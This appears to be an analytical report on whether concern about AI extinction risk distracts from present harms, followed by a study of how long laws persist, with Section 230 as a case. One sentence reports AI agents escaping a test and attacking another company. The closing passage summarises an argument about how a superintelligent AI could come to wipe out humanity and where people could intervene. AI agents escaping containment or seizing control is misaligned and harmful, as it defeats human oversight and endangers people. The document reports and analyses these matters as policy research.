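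Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Three ratings matter most here:

- capability, or whether AI was likely to cause a problem or capable of causing it;
- likelihood, or how probable the outcome was within ten years;
- impact, or how significant it would be if it happened.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and about all three in Study 3.

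The headlines about existential risk did affect what people thought. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Even so, participants considered immediate harms more likely. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines would lower ratings of immediate risks. Their effects on those ratings were as follows:

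| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and testing more hypotheses makes it more likely that at least one will meet that threshold by chance.

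Six of the seven estimates are increases, which is the opposite of distraction, although only the first is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance but would have met it easily without the adjustment. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, since discrimination or job loss may seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction.

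Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. It had more participants, and each rated every statement, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Study 3's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 suggests that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so an effect as large as Study 2's is unlikely among the Americans it sampled. The effect might be real but confined to Britain, where it would have to be about 0.8 points, but there is no obvious reason to expect that. The most likely explanation is that Study 2's result was mostly chance.

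These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. The control group read nothing, so the experiments did not test what happens when a newspaper runs a story about extinction in place of one about discrimination. Participants could also rate every risk as highly as they liked, so they did not have to choose between them.

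A headline experiment also cannot show how an institution divides a fixed budget or timetable, because editors, donors and ministers have to make choices that survey participants do not. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly treat the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open whether it occurs in agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention, in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI.

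### What moves people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which campaign messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey, conducted in October 2025, showed 1,063 Americans messages from a set of 18, with three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants had to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

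Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they were fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

If extinction motivates people so little, it is probably not distracting the public from present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

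The test measured only relative preferences, so it cannot show that anyone would have signed a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers belong to organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had an interest in finding out what works but also a view about how to use the results. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build political demand for measures against AI's risks, including the extreme ones. In such a campaign, concern about extinction would lead to more attention to present harms.

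### News coverage and research

Counts of news coverage give little support to the idea that extinction has come to dominate coverage of AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched Swedish newspaper opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Three researchers divided the articles between them and judged whether each one's core argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. From 2022 onwards the articles put more emphasis on near-term risks, even though the open letters appeared in this period and Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter, is a well-known voice in the Swedish debate. But 74 opinion pieces from one country are a small sample.

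A larger study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers online news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The study used an OpenAI model to find and classify 36,793 harms reported in 12,385 articles between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37 per cent covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31 per cent covered malicious use, and 20 per cent covered discrimination and toxic content. Failures of AI systems also appeared in 20 per cent.

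That last category covers ordinary malfunctions as well as the danger that AI will pursue its own goals, so extinction accounts for only part of the 20 per cent. Extinction's share probably varied with an outlet's politics. Within this category, right-wing American outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-wing ones wrote about unreliable products.

Allaham and colleagues could use only articles that were free to read, and they did not examine whether stories about discrimination became rarer as stories about extinction became more common. Their figures therefore show that present harms received the most coverage, but not whether those harms would have received the same coverage if nobody had written about extinction.

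Crawford and Calo first made the complaint about research, where the evidence is thinner. Few of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry, but the specialist literature on AI risks gives extreme risks a good deal of space. Of the 65 documents used in a catalogue kept at MIT, 48 per cent discuss AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, while 63 per cent discuss unfair discrimination. Neither the survey nor the catalogue shows what researchers would have studied if concern about extinction had never spread.

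### Searches, followers and grants

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on data that Grunewald, who works in AI governance, collected in 2023. Grunewald had noticed that neither side gave evidence for its view on whether attention to extinction distracts from present harms, and looked for signs of distraction in several places.

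The first was Google searches. Concern about extinction received heavy coverage in the spring of 2023, and Grunewald estimated how interest in it affected searches for 14 topics, campaigners and organisations connected with present harms. Grunewald assumed that general interest in AI drives searches for both extinction and the other topics, and, after accounting for this, attributed the remaining connection to interest in extinction.

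Ten of the 14 estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Two were positive, for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League. The other two were negative. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much searches typically vary), searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.44) and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1.

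The negative estimates fit the distraction hypothesis, but the model is too weak to establish them. It assumes that other influences on interest in extinction are unrelated to other influences on interest in copyright. A single news event could violate that assumption by affecting interest in both. Many people who search for "copyright" also aren't thinking about AI, and searches for both terms were higher after that spring than before it. The two positive estimates have the same weakness, and Grunewald acknowledged that all this evidence was weak.

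Critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of concern. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, all had sudden jumps in followers. This suggests that the dispute made these critics better known, though some of the new followers may have wanted to read about the dispute over extinction rather than about bias.

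Grants are a more direct measure of resources. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced they would spend more than $200 million on present harms, but did not say over what period.

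These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they don't show whether the groups would have received more if donors had never heard of existential risk. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change of priorities in the spring might not have been visible by August. The donations to the Future of Life Institute that Thorstad mentioned were far larger, at over $600 million. But they took money away from work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. Finding out would require following individual donors over several years, which Grunewald's list of grants does not do.

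### What governments have discussed

Grunewald's strongest evidence about governments is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It came after months of warnings about extinction and still addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Even Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy, although introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one.

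Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the hypothesis better. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national policies were better places to deal with other harms. That is a reasonable division of labour if those processes and policies do address them. Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out, but gave it less weight than the executive order.

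A US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Two were about journalism and election deepfakes, so future dangers had not taken over the subcommittee's agenda. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found a different problem, which was that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and used their accounts of AI's effects to argue for the forms of regulation they preferred.

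Extinction was even less prominent in the states. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, a study published in July 2026, examined the 18 reports they could find from committees that state governments or legislatures had set up to study AI. The earliest dates from 2020 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. The researchers recorded every risk the committees mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with the MIT catalogue:

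| Risk | State committee reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

None of these committees discussed AI pursuing its own goals, so time spent on that risk cannot explain why they didn't deal more thoroughly with discrimination or privacy. Their attention is more likely to have gone to AI's promised economic benefits, which they discussed in more depth than the risks. Migineishvili and colleagues also found many of the recommendations vague, often little more than requests for further study.

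These reports cannot establish what happened in Washington, where AI companies and campaigners concentrate their efforts. They also do not show whether laws meant to prevent catastrophe displaced other laws, which depends on what legislatures later passed.

The federal centre that tests frontier models leaves bias out of the description of its work, but concern about extinction may not have displaced it. The Trump administration, which reshaped the centre, had begun to dismantle Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation, and it might have dropped bias even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

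### Whether companies gain from talk of extinction

Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accused corporate labs of using poor research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They pointed to the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary promises that Bender and Hanna considered toothless.

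Kayser-Bril (2026) made a fuller version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which AlgorithmWatch published in April 2026. He compared AI companies with cigarette companies, whose executives responded to evidence of harm by demanding more of it. AI executives, he argued, instead exaggerate a future danger so that current harms look small, and present themselves as the only people able to control it. He noted that the executives who signed the pause letter did not pause their own work.

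Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating in 2023. In a speech that September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He adds that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

This sequence of events is consistent with the charge but does not prove it. Von der Leyen may have wanted a weaker law because she was worried about European competitiveness. Kayser-Bril infers the companies' motive and cites no internal document or witness. He also attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the Center for AI Safety published it and many academics signed it. He says that US government documents, such as those from 2016, never listed societal collapse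 among AI's risks, but the White House report of that year did discuss fears of superintelligence before setting them aside.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the charge more systematically, reconstructing the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these four effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

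Funding for generative AI did rise, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have increased both investment and fear. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but rich industries usually are, and the tobacco and energy industries gained their influence while playing down risks. They also found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. For example, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline.

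Their example among politicians is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They also doubt that frightening people about the future is a sensible way to avoid regulation, because frightened legislators may regulate more.

They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about current AI might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless. But they conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

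Their analysis is useful mainly because it separates correlation from cause, but it is less convincing as a refutation. Newsom is one governor, and Google had to respond to a public embarrassment whatever it was saying about the future. Distraction could also happen outside the four effects, for instance if ambitious young researchers choose to work on extinction because it pays better. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

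A company can also benefit without having planned to. A voluntary promise about future systems costs it very little today, while a legal duty to test recruitment software for bias costs money immediately. A company whose executives sincerely fear extinction would still save money if politicians accepted the promise instead of imposing the duty. Legislators can therefore ask whether a company that wants rules about catastrophe also opposes rules about the harm its products do now, without having to determine its motives.

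The state committees' reports are weak evidence against a coordinated strategy. Industry was well represented in the committees' work, and in New Jersey it supplied 19 of the 35 outside contributors. If companies were routinely using extinction to divert regulators, the 18 reports should show some trace of it. But companies might save that argument for national governments, which are more likely to pass the laws the industry fears most.

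### The evidence at each level

The distraction hypothesis is weakest as a claim about individuals, and at the other levels it remains mostly untested.

| Level | What the evidence supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Individual concern | Headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms | The effect of heavy coverage over months or years |
| Media | Present harms led news coverage up to 2024 | Whether stories about them became rarer when extinction was in the news |
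| Research | Few AI researchers named extinction as their main worry in 2024 | Whether it changed what researchers chose to study |
| Funding | Grants to some leading groups rose in 2023 | Whether any donors moved money from present harms to extinction |
| Government | The 2023 executive order and the state reports covered present harms | Whether officials would otherwise have done more about them |

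Nearly all of this evidence also comes from before 2026. When Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments, no AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company. By the time Mollick complained in November 2026, extinction was a much bigger part of the news, and its effect on attention to other subjects may have grown. A government worried about this could give work on present harms its own staff and budget, which officials who deal with catastrophe could not draw on.

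## How long policy choices last

A law passed in 2026 can affect a danger in 2050 only if the law, or something it caused, still exists then. The argument from policy persistence therefore depends on how long laws usually last. If they last only a few years, officials in the 2040s will write the rules that matter for that danger.

### How an early choice becomes hard to change

Economists call a process path dependent when small early events have a lasting effect on its outcome. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. QWERTY was one of several layouts in the late nineteenth century, and it gained a modest early lead. Typists then began to learn touch typing, which tied their skill to one layout. Employers bought QWERTY machines because most trained typists knew QWERTY, and new typists learned it because most employers had the machines.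 By the time August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, switching would have meant retraining a whole profession.

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how such a lead can become permanent. Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half of them prefer A by 4 points and half prefer B by 4 points, but every existing user makes a technology worth 1 point more to the next buyer. At first people buy what they like. But if the order in which they happen to arrive puts either technology more than 4 users ahead, every later buyer does better by choosing it, including those who prefer the other.

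The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is even more prone than markets to getting locked into early choices. Politicians rarely look far beyond the next election, it is hard to tell which policies are working, and the people who design institutions often deliberately make them difficult to change. Suppose a state requires companies to audit their AI models under a particular technical standard. Auditors learn the standard, and neighbouring states copy it because trained auditors already exist. The audit firms come to depend on the standard for their income and lobby to keep it. After 15 years, a new standard would have to be enough of an improvement to justify retraining the auditors and overcoming the firms' lobbying.

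In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) developed a theory of how groups come to depend on a policy. People who benefit from a policy do things that make it worth more to them in future. For instance, a manufacturer that receives a subsidy might build a second factory instead of moving into another business, and it will then fight harder for the subsidy than it did at the start. Coate and Morris showed that this can lead to a sequence of policies that is worse for some people, and better for nobody, than another possible sequence.

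Even an order that a hostile successor could cancel may last if, while in force, it strengthens the groups that want it. Presidents often act alone when those groups are too weak to get a policy through Congress, and the same weakness makes the policy easy to cancel. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a paper on presidential power, discusses the example of the Obama Justice Department's lax stance on cannabis, which the first Trump administration failed to reverse.

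### Whether people get stuck with worse options

Path dependence would matter less if people usually escaped from bad choices. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued since 1990 that they do, and that many famous counterexamples are wrong. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin 2001) reviews their long dispute with David. The case against QWERTY relied heavily on US Navy tests from the 1940s that favoured Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the tests were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a government test in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than typists who had more practice on QWERTY.

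They also objected to how people define a bad outcome. If a new keyboard would save a typist £300 over a career and retraining costs £500, keeping the old keyboard is sensible, even if the new one would have been the better choice at the start. Being stuck is harmful only if switching would be worth the cost and people still don't switch. In a market, a seller who spots such a case can profit from it, for instance by paying for the retraining.

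An experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan supports them. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the two looked for people who would stay with an inferior product over time and found none. But the experiment shows only that people can abandon an inferior product when switching is easy, as it is in a small laboratory market.

QWERTY may be path dependent even if it is a good keyboard layout. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability calculations and electronic searches to examine the layout's origins, and found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped its development. That claim is about whether history could have gone differently, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis mainly asked whether people ended up worse off.

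Their objection is weaker for laws than for keyboards, because nobody can sell a better law and keep the profit, and a citizen who dislikes the current law cannot individually switch to another. But a legislature can change the rule for everybody at once, which typists cannot do. Analogies with technology therefore do not settle how long laws last.

### Studies of the distant past

Many economics papers seem to show that institutions and events can matter for centuries. Economists have linked medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis, and the slave trade to weaker economic development in Africa today. If these results are right, it is easier to believe that AI rules written now could shape the distant future.

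Many of these studies have a statistical problem because they compare places, and neighbouring places tend to be alike in almost every respect. A historical event and a modern outcome may therefore follow the same geographical pattern by chance. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated this with simulations of 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value, generated independently of each other, but made nearby towns similar. An ordinary test should have found a significant link in about 5 per cent of the simulations, but it found one in 38 per cent.

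Conley and Kelly then took a leading result from each of 30 published studies, most of which had reported odds of about one in a thousand or less that chance would produce so strong a link. After they allowed for broad geographical trends and the similarity of neighbouring places, two of the 30 results were significant at the usual 5 per cent level and two more at 10 per cent. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Kelly had already replaced the historical variables in 28 papers with random patterns. For some variables whose apparent effect had odds of one in a million of arising by chance, more than a third of the random patterns explained the modern outcome better.

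These results don't rule out lasting effects of history. Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result may mean only that the data are too poor to measure an effect, and that they were not trying to refute any particular study. But the results do mean that nobody should cite the impressive statistics in this literature to support a claim about AI policy.

### Votes that could have gone either way

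A better test would compare policies that differed only in whether they became law. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found such cases in American state referendums, and studied more than 800 policies that voters had narrowly accepted or rejected since 1900. He included a referendum if the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, usually 50 per cent, and traced whether the policy, or a version of it, was in force in later years. In the abstract, published in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (November 2023), he presented the paper as the first systematic evidence on how persistent policy choices are.

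The method is called a regression discontinuity design. A policy that wins 70 per cent of the vote is probably more popular than one that wins 30 per cent, and might last longer for that reason alone. But a policy with 50.3 per cent is hardly more popular than one with 49.7 per cent, and rain on polling day might have reversed the results. If policies that narrowly passed are much more likely to be in force decades later than those that narrowly failed, the vote itself is the likely cause.

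Freitas-Groff found that many of the narrow losers passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but that this then levelled off. A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrow losers. The effect of winning was at least as large 20 and 40 years after the vote.

These figures imply a minimum for how much time in force a narrow win adds. The expected extra time in any given year is the winners' chance of being in force minus the losers' chance. If that gap is at least about 0.4 in each of 100 years, the total is at least about 40 years. The true total is higher because the gap starts close to 1, with nearly all the winners and none of the losers in force. If the gap fell in a straight line from 1 to 0.4, it would average 0.7 and the total would be 70 years. It fell faster at first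 and more slowly later, so the total is probably between 40 and 70 years.

People who evaluate political campaigns have often assumed that winning brings a policy forward by about five years. The referendum figures suggest at least eight times as long. Freitas-Groff estimates an average of at least 100 extra years, because the gap was closing so slowly by the end of the century, but this projects the trend beyond his data.

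The result held for liberal and conservative policies and across subjects. It was no weaker for policies with larger effects on state budgets, so the laws that lasted were not just trivial ones. The effect grew when Freitas-Groff left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, since legislatures often repeal such laws. He found a similar pattern in acts of Congress, state legislation and referendums abroad, though with fewer cases and shorter histories.

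The study's most striking figure comes from an old and relatively small group, because only policies voted on in the first quarter of the twentieth century can have a hundred-year record. States also copy one another, so the 800 votes may contain less independent information than 800 unrelated votes would. But Kelly's objection to the historical studies mostly does not apply, because Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed instead of looking for a match between two maps.

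Close votes are also weak evidence about landslides. A later version of the paper added a simulation in which the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support, because popular policies are more likely to pass eventually anyway.

In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied local votes on preserving land in the United States. Municipalities where a proposal narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than municipalities where one narrowly passed. Later votes therefore made up a little over a quarter of the original one-proposal difference. Gill and his colleagues emphasise how often an early defeat is reversed, but by this measure most of the difference remained. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that the gap narrows early and then stays wide.

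A close vote can also affect policy by changing who makes it. Research summarised by LSE (2015) found that American legislators who barely win their first election often win re-election many times, partly because incumbents have a large advantage. They keep voting much as they did at first, even when their constituents disagree with many of their positions, so a nearly tied election can influence legislative votes for decades.

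### Why defeated policies stay defeated

Freitas-Groff favours the explanation that policies last because people lose interest in changing them. A proposal usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and afterwards interest tends to fall back to normal. Supporters of a policy that narrowly lost turn to other causes, and so do opponents of one that narrowly won. The law then stays as the vote left it, even if most voters would now prefer something else. Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short account of his dissertation, describes a game-theoretic model in which this rise and fall of interest makes policies persist.

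He did not find evidence that people change their minds once a policy is in force, or that policies build up their own support. The best evidence that laws last therefore gives little support to the best-known explanation, Coate and Morris's theory that a law survives because its beneficiaries increasingly need it. Beneficiaries may still protect some laws, such as farm subsidies, but across hundreds of state policies neglect seems to have been more important.

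How long a new law will last depends partly on why it survives. A growing group of defenders makes it safer with time, but if it survives because nobody is thinking about it, it becomes vulnerable once somebody does.

Freitas-Groff's data contain some signs of this, though none of the differences was dramatic. Policies that received more news coverage before the election campaign, or that directly affected more people, persisted less. So did policies that politicians could easily adjust. Unlike a ban, a tax can be set at 2, 3 or 5 per cent, and a defeated tax often returned later at a lower rate. Failed bills in Congress also tended to pass later in a weaker form.

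AI has both features associated with weaker persistence. By late 2026 it was one of the most widely covered subjects in politics, and its effects reach nearly everybody. Most proposed AI rules also contain numbers that legislators can bargain over, such as the size of a fine or the deadline for reporting an incident. If a strong bill fails this year, a weaker one may well pass next year. The effect for a prominent AI law is therefore probably smaller than 40 points, though nobody has measured it.

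Attention to AI is uneven, however. Journalists write about whether a bill would ban superintelligence, but few write about which agency would enforce it or how it defines a developer. If attention prompts legislators to revise a law, the provisions that get less of it may last longer.

Suppose that a rule on containing AI agents would do 100 units of good in 2050 by reducing the risk of catastrophe, and that the vote on it this year is close. If passing the rule now raises the chance that it is in force in 2050 by 40 percentage points, the vote is worth 40 units for its effect in 2050 alone. If heavy coverage cuts that increase to 15 points, the vote is worth 15 units. Both values are well above zero, so a distant risk can matter to a present vote even if AI laws last much less well than other laws. But people who talk as though today's legislators were writing the rules for 2050 implicitly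 count the full 100 units, which is far too many in either case.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

The philosopher William MacAskill uses three quantities to judge how much an event matters in the long run. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define them for a state of affairs, such as a law being in force, and an event that affects it, such as a vote:

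- Persistence is T, the total time for which the state of affairs lasts, given the event.
- Contingency is ΔT / T, where ΔT is the extra time that the event causes. It is 1 if the state of affairs would never have come about otherwise, and 0 if the event made no difference to how long it lasted.
- Significance is ΔV / ΔT, where ΔV is the extra value that the event causes. It is the average value of each extra year.

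Multiplying the three gives ΔV, the value that the event adds. Suppose a law passes now and lasts 60 years. If it had failed, a similar law would have passed 15 years later and ended on the same date. The vote added 15 of the 60 years, so its contingency is a quarter. If each of those years is worth £2 million, the vote was worth £2 million × 60 × ¼, or £30 million. Ignoring contingency and crediting the vote with all 60 years would give £120 million.

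The same calculation works with averages when the outcome is uncertain. In the referendum study, policies that narrowly passed were in force for roughly 80 per cent or more of the century, and those that narrowly failed for roughly 40 per cent or less. Contingency for a close vote was therefore about half or more.

Significance depends only on the years of benefit that the event adds. MacAskill and his colleagues illustrate this with a benefit that doubles each period, so that it is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. Without the event, people would enjoy the benefit only in the second and third periods. The event adds the first and fourth, which are worth 9 in total, so the significance is their average, 4.5. Persistence is 4 periods and contingency is ½, so multiplying the three gives 4.5 × 4 × ½ = 9, the total value the event adds.

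Suppose a government passes an AI safety rule in 2026 that would otherwise have passed in 2040. Having the rule in those years is extremely valuable if AI becomes dangerous in 2032. If AI becomes dangerous in 2050, passing the rule early does nothing to reduce that danger, because the rule would have been in force by then anyway. People who expect the danger late should therefore care most about votes that decide whether a rule ever exists, while those who expect it soon have reason to care about a delay of even a few years.

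### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, is often cited as an early technology law that shaped everything after it. In effect, the law does not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, so someone who is defamed on a website can sue the person who wrote the post but usually not the website. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith, but it does not protect anyone from federal criminal law.

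The law has lasted 30 years so far, and almost everyone considers it very significant, although people disagree about whether it is good or bad. Talking Points Memo's *Behind the Misguided Bipartisan Push to Muzzle Free Speech Online* argues that the open internet could not exist without it. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued at a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the law had let technology companies escape accountability, and warned Congress not to repeat the mistake with AI.

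Contingency is harder to judge. Tuccille (2026), in *Section 230's Legal Protections for Internet Speech Face New Challenge*, recounts that court decisions before Section 230 had left online services to choose between leaving everything up and taking responsibility for everything their users posted. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe like a bookshop, which is not normally liable for the contents of books it has not read. In 1995 a New York state court held that Prodigy, which did moderate its message boards, could be liable as a publisher. A company that moderated its service therefore took on more legal risk than one that did not.

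That situation was unpopular and probably would not have lasted. Congress protected websites against some copyright claims in 1998, New York's highest court protected Prodigy in another defamation case in 1999 without relying on Section 230, and the European Union adopted its own protection for websites in 2000. If Congress had rejected Section 230 in 1996, some legal protection would probably have appeared within a few years. If a similar law had passed in 2000, the 1996 vote would account for only 4 of the law's 30 years, a contingency of about 0.13.

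The European and copyright rules are narrower than Section 230. They generally protect a service only if it removes unlawful material once it knows about it, whereas American courts soon read Section 230 as protecting services even after someone had complained. The United States would probably have ended up with some shield anyway, but such a broad one may well have depended on the wording Congress chose in 1996 and on how the first judges interpreted it. A legislator who wants to know whether an AI bill will set the course for decades should ask whether each provision would appear in a later bill anyway, because some probably would and others would not.

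Attempts to repeal Section 230 have achieved little. President Trump publicly pressed Congress to repeal the whole law more than five years before the 2026 hearing, and members of both parties have introduced bills to do so. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced one that would end Section 230 at the start of 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026) reported that ten members of the Judiciary Committee had joined as co-sponsors. But at the hearing, senators from both parties largely rejected full repeal, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). They included Ted Cruz, who had once called for it. By then Congress had not changed the law for nearly eight years, and there was little sign of agreement on how to change it next.

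Attention does not necessarily make a law less durable. Section 230 has had a huge amount of it since 2020, yet its text has barely changed. One reason is that its critics want opposite things. Cruz complained at the hearing that technology companies had become "the new speech police", while Brian Schatz, a Democrat, has criticised them for failing to remove fraud and abuse. Each side can block the other's reform. The coalitions around AI are also divided, so a prominent AI law might survive because its opponents cannot agree on a replacement. Section 230 is only one case, so it does not show how often this happens.

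### When a law and its effects come apart

Section 230 also shows that courts can change what a law does while it stays in force, so counting the years it has lasted is not enough. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the law gives companies a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued. A company may still win its case, but it may have to spend much longer in court first. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, argue that the law's main benefit was getting weak cases dismissed early, and that the courts have been weakening it for three or four years. They strongly support the law and may exaggerate the damage, but its practical effect has still changed a great deal without any vote in Congress.

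Freitas-Groff's study measures whether a policy is in force, so it would count a law that judges had weakened in this way as having survived. It also doesn't measure whether a surviving law still does any good, so the benefits may not last for the estimated 40 extra years in force. He suggests that when policies last this long, changes in technology may make them useless before politicians repeal them. This is a particular concern for AI, where a rule tied to today's models could become outdated within a few years.

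A law's effects can also outlast it. If Congress repealed Section 230, the companies that grew up under it would keep their users, money and lawyers. Coate and Morris used their theory to explain how a lender might permanently change a country's politics by making it drop a policy as a condition of a loan. While the policy is gone, the people who had benefited from it stop investing in ways that depend on it, so they have less reason to demand it back when the condition ends. A temporary AI rule could work in the same way. If companies had to keep their most capable models off the open internet for five years, they might design their research around that limit and find it cheaper to continue than to change back. Five years without the limit might likewise leave them with products and customers that depend on not having it.

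## Whether decisions can be left until the risk is clearer

Because early laws tend to stay in place, legislators might prefer to wait until they know what to write. Waiting does little harm if governments will have other chances to act before a catastrophe becomes possible and will know more by then.

### Later chances to act

Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in Noema in 2023 that even if someone built a superintelligent AI, people would have later chances to stop it from wiping out humanity. The AI would depend on power stations, mines, shipping and chip factories, all of which people run. If it killed those people, it would soon stop working, so it would have no reason to kill them until machines ran the entire economy. That is a long way off, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and people could change course at each stage. Governments would also have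 to decide whether to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and his co-authors call these decisions checkpoints and expect them to give plenty of warning.

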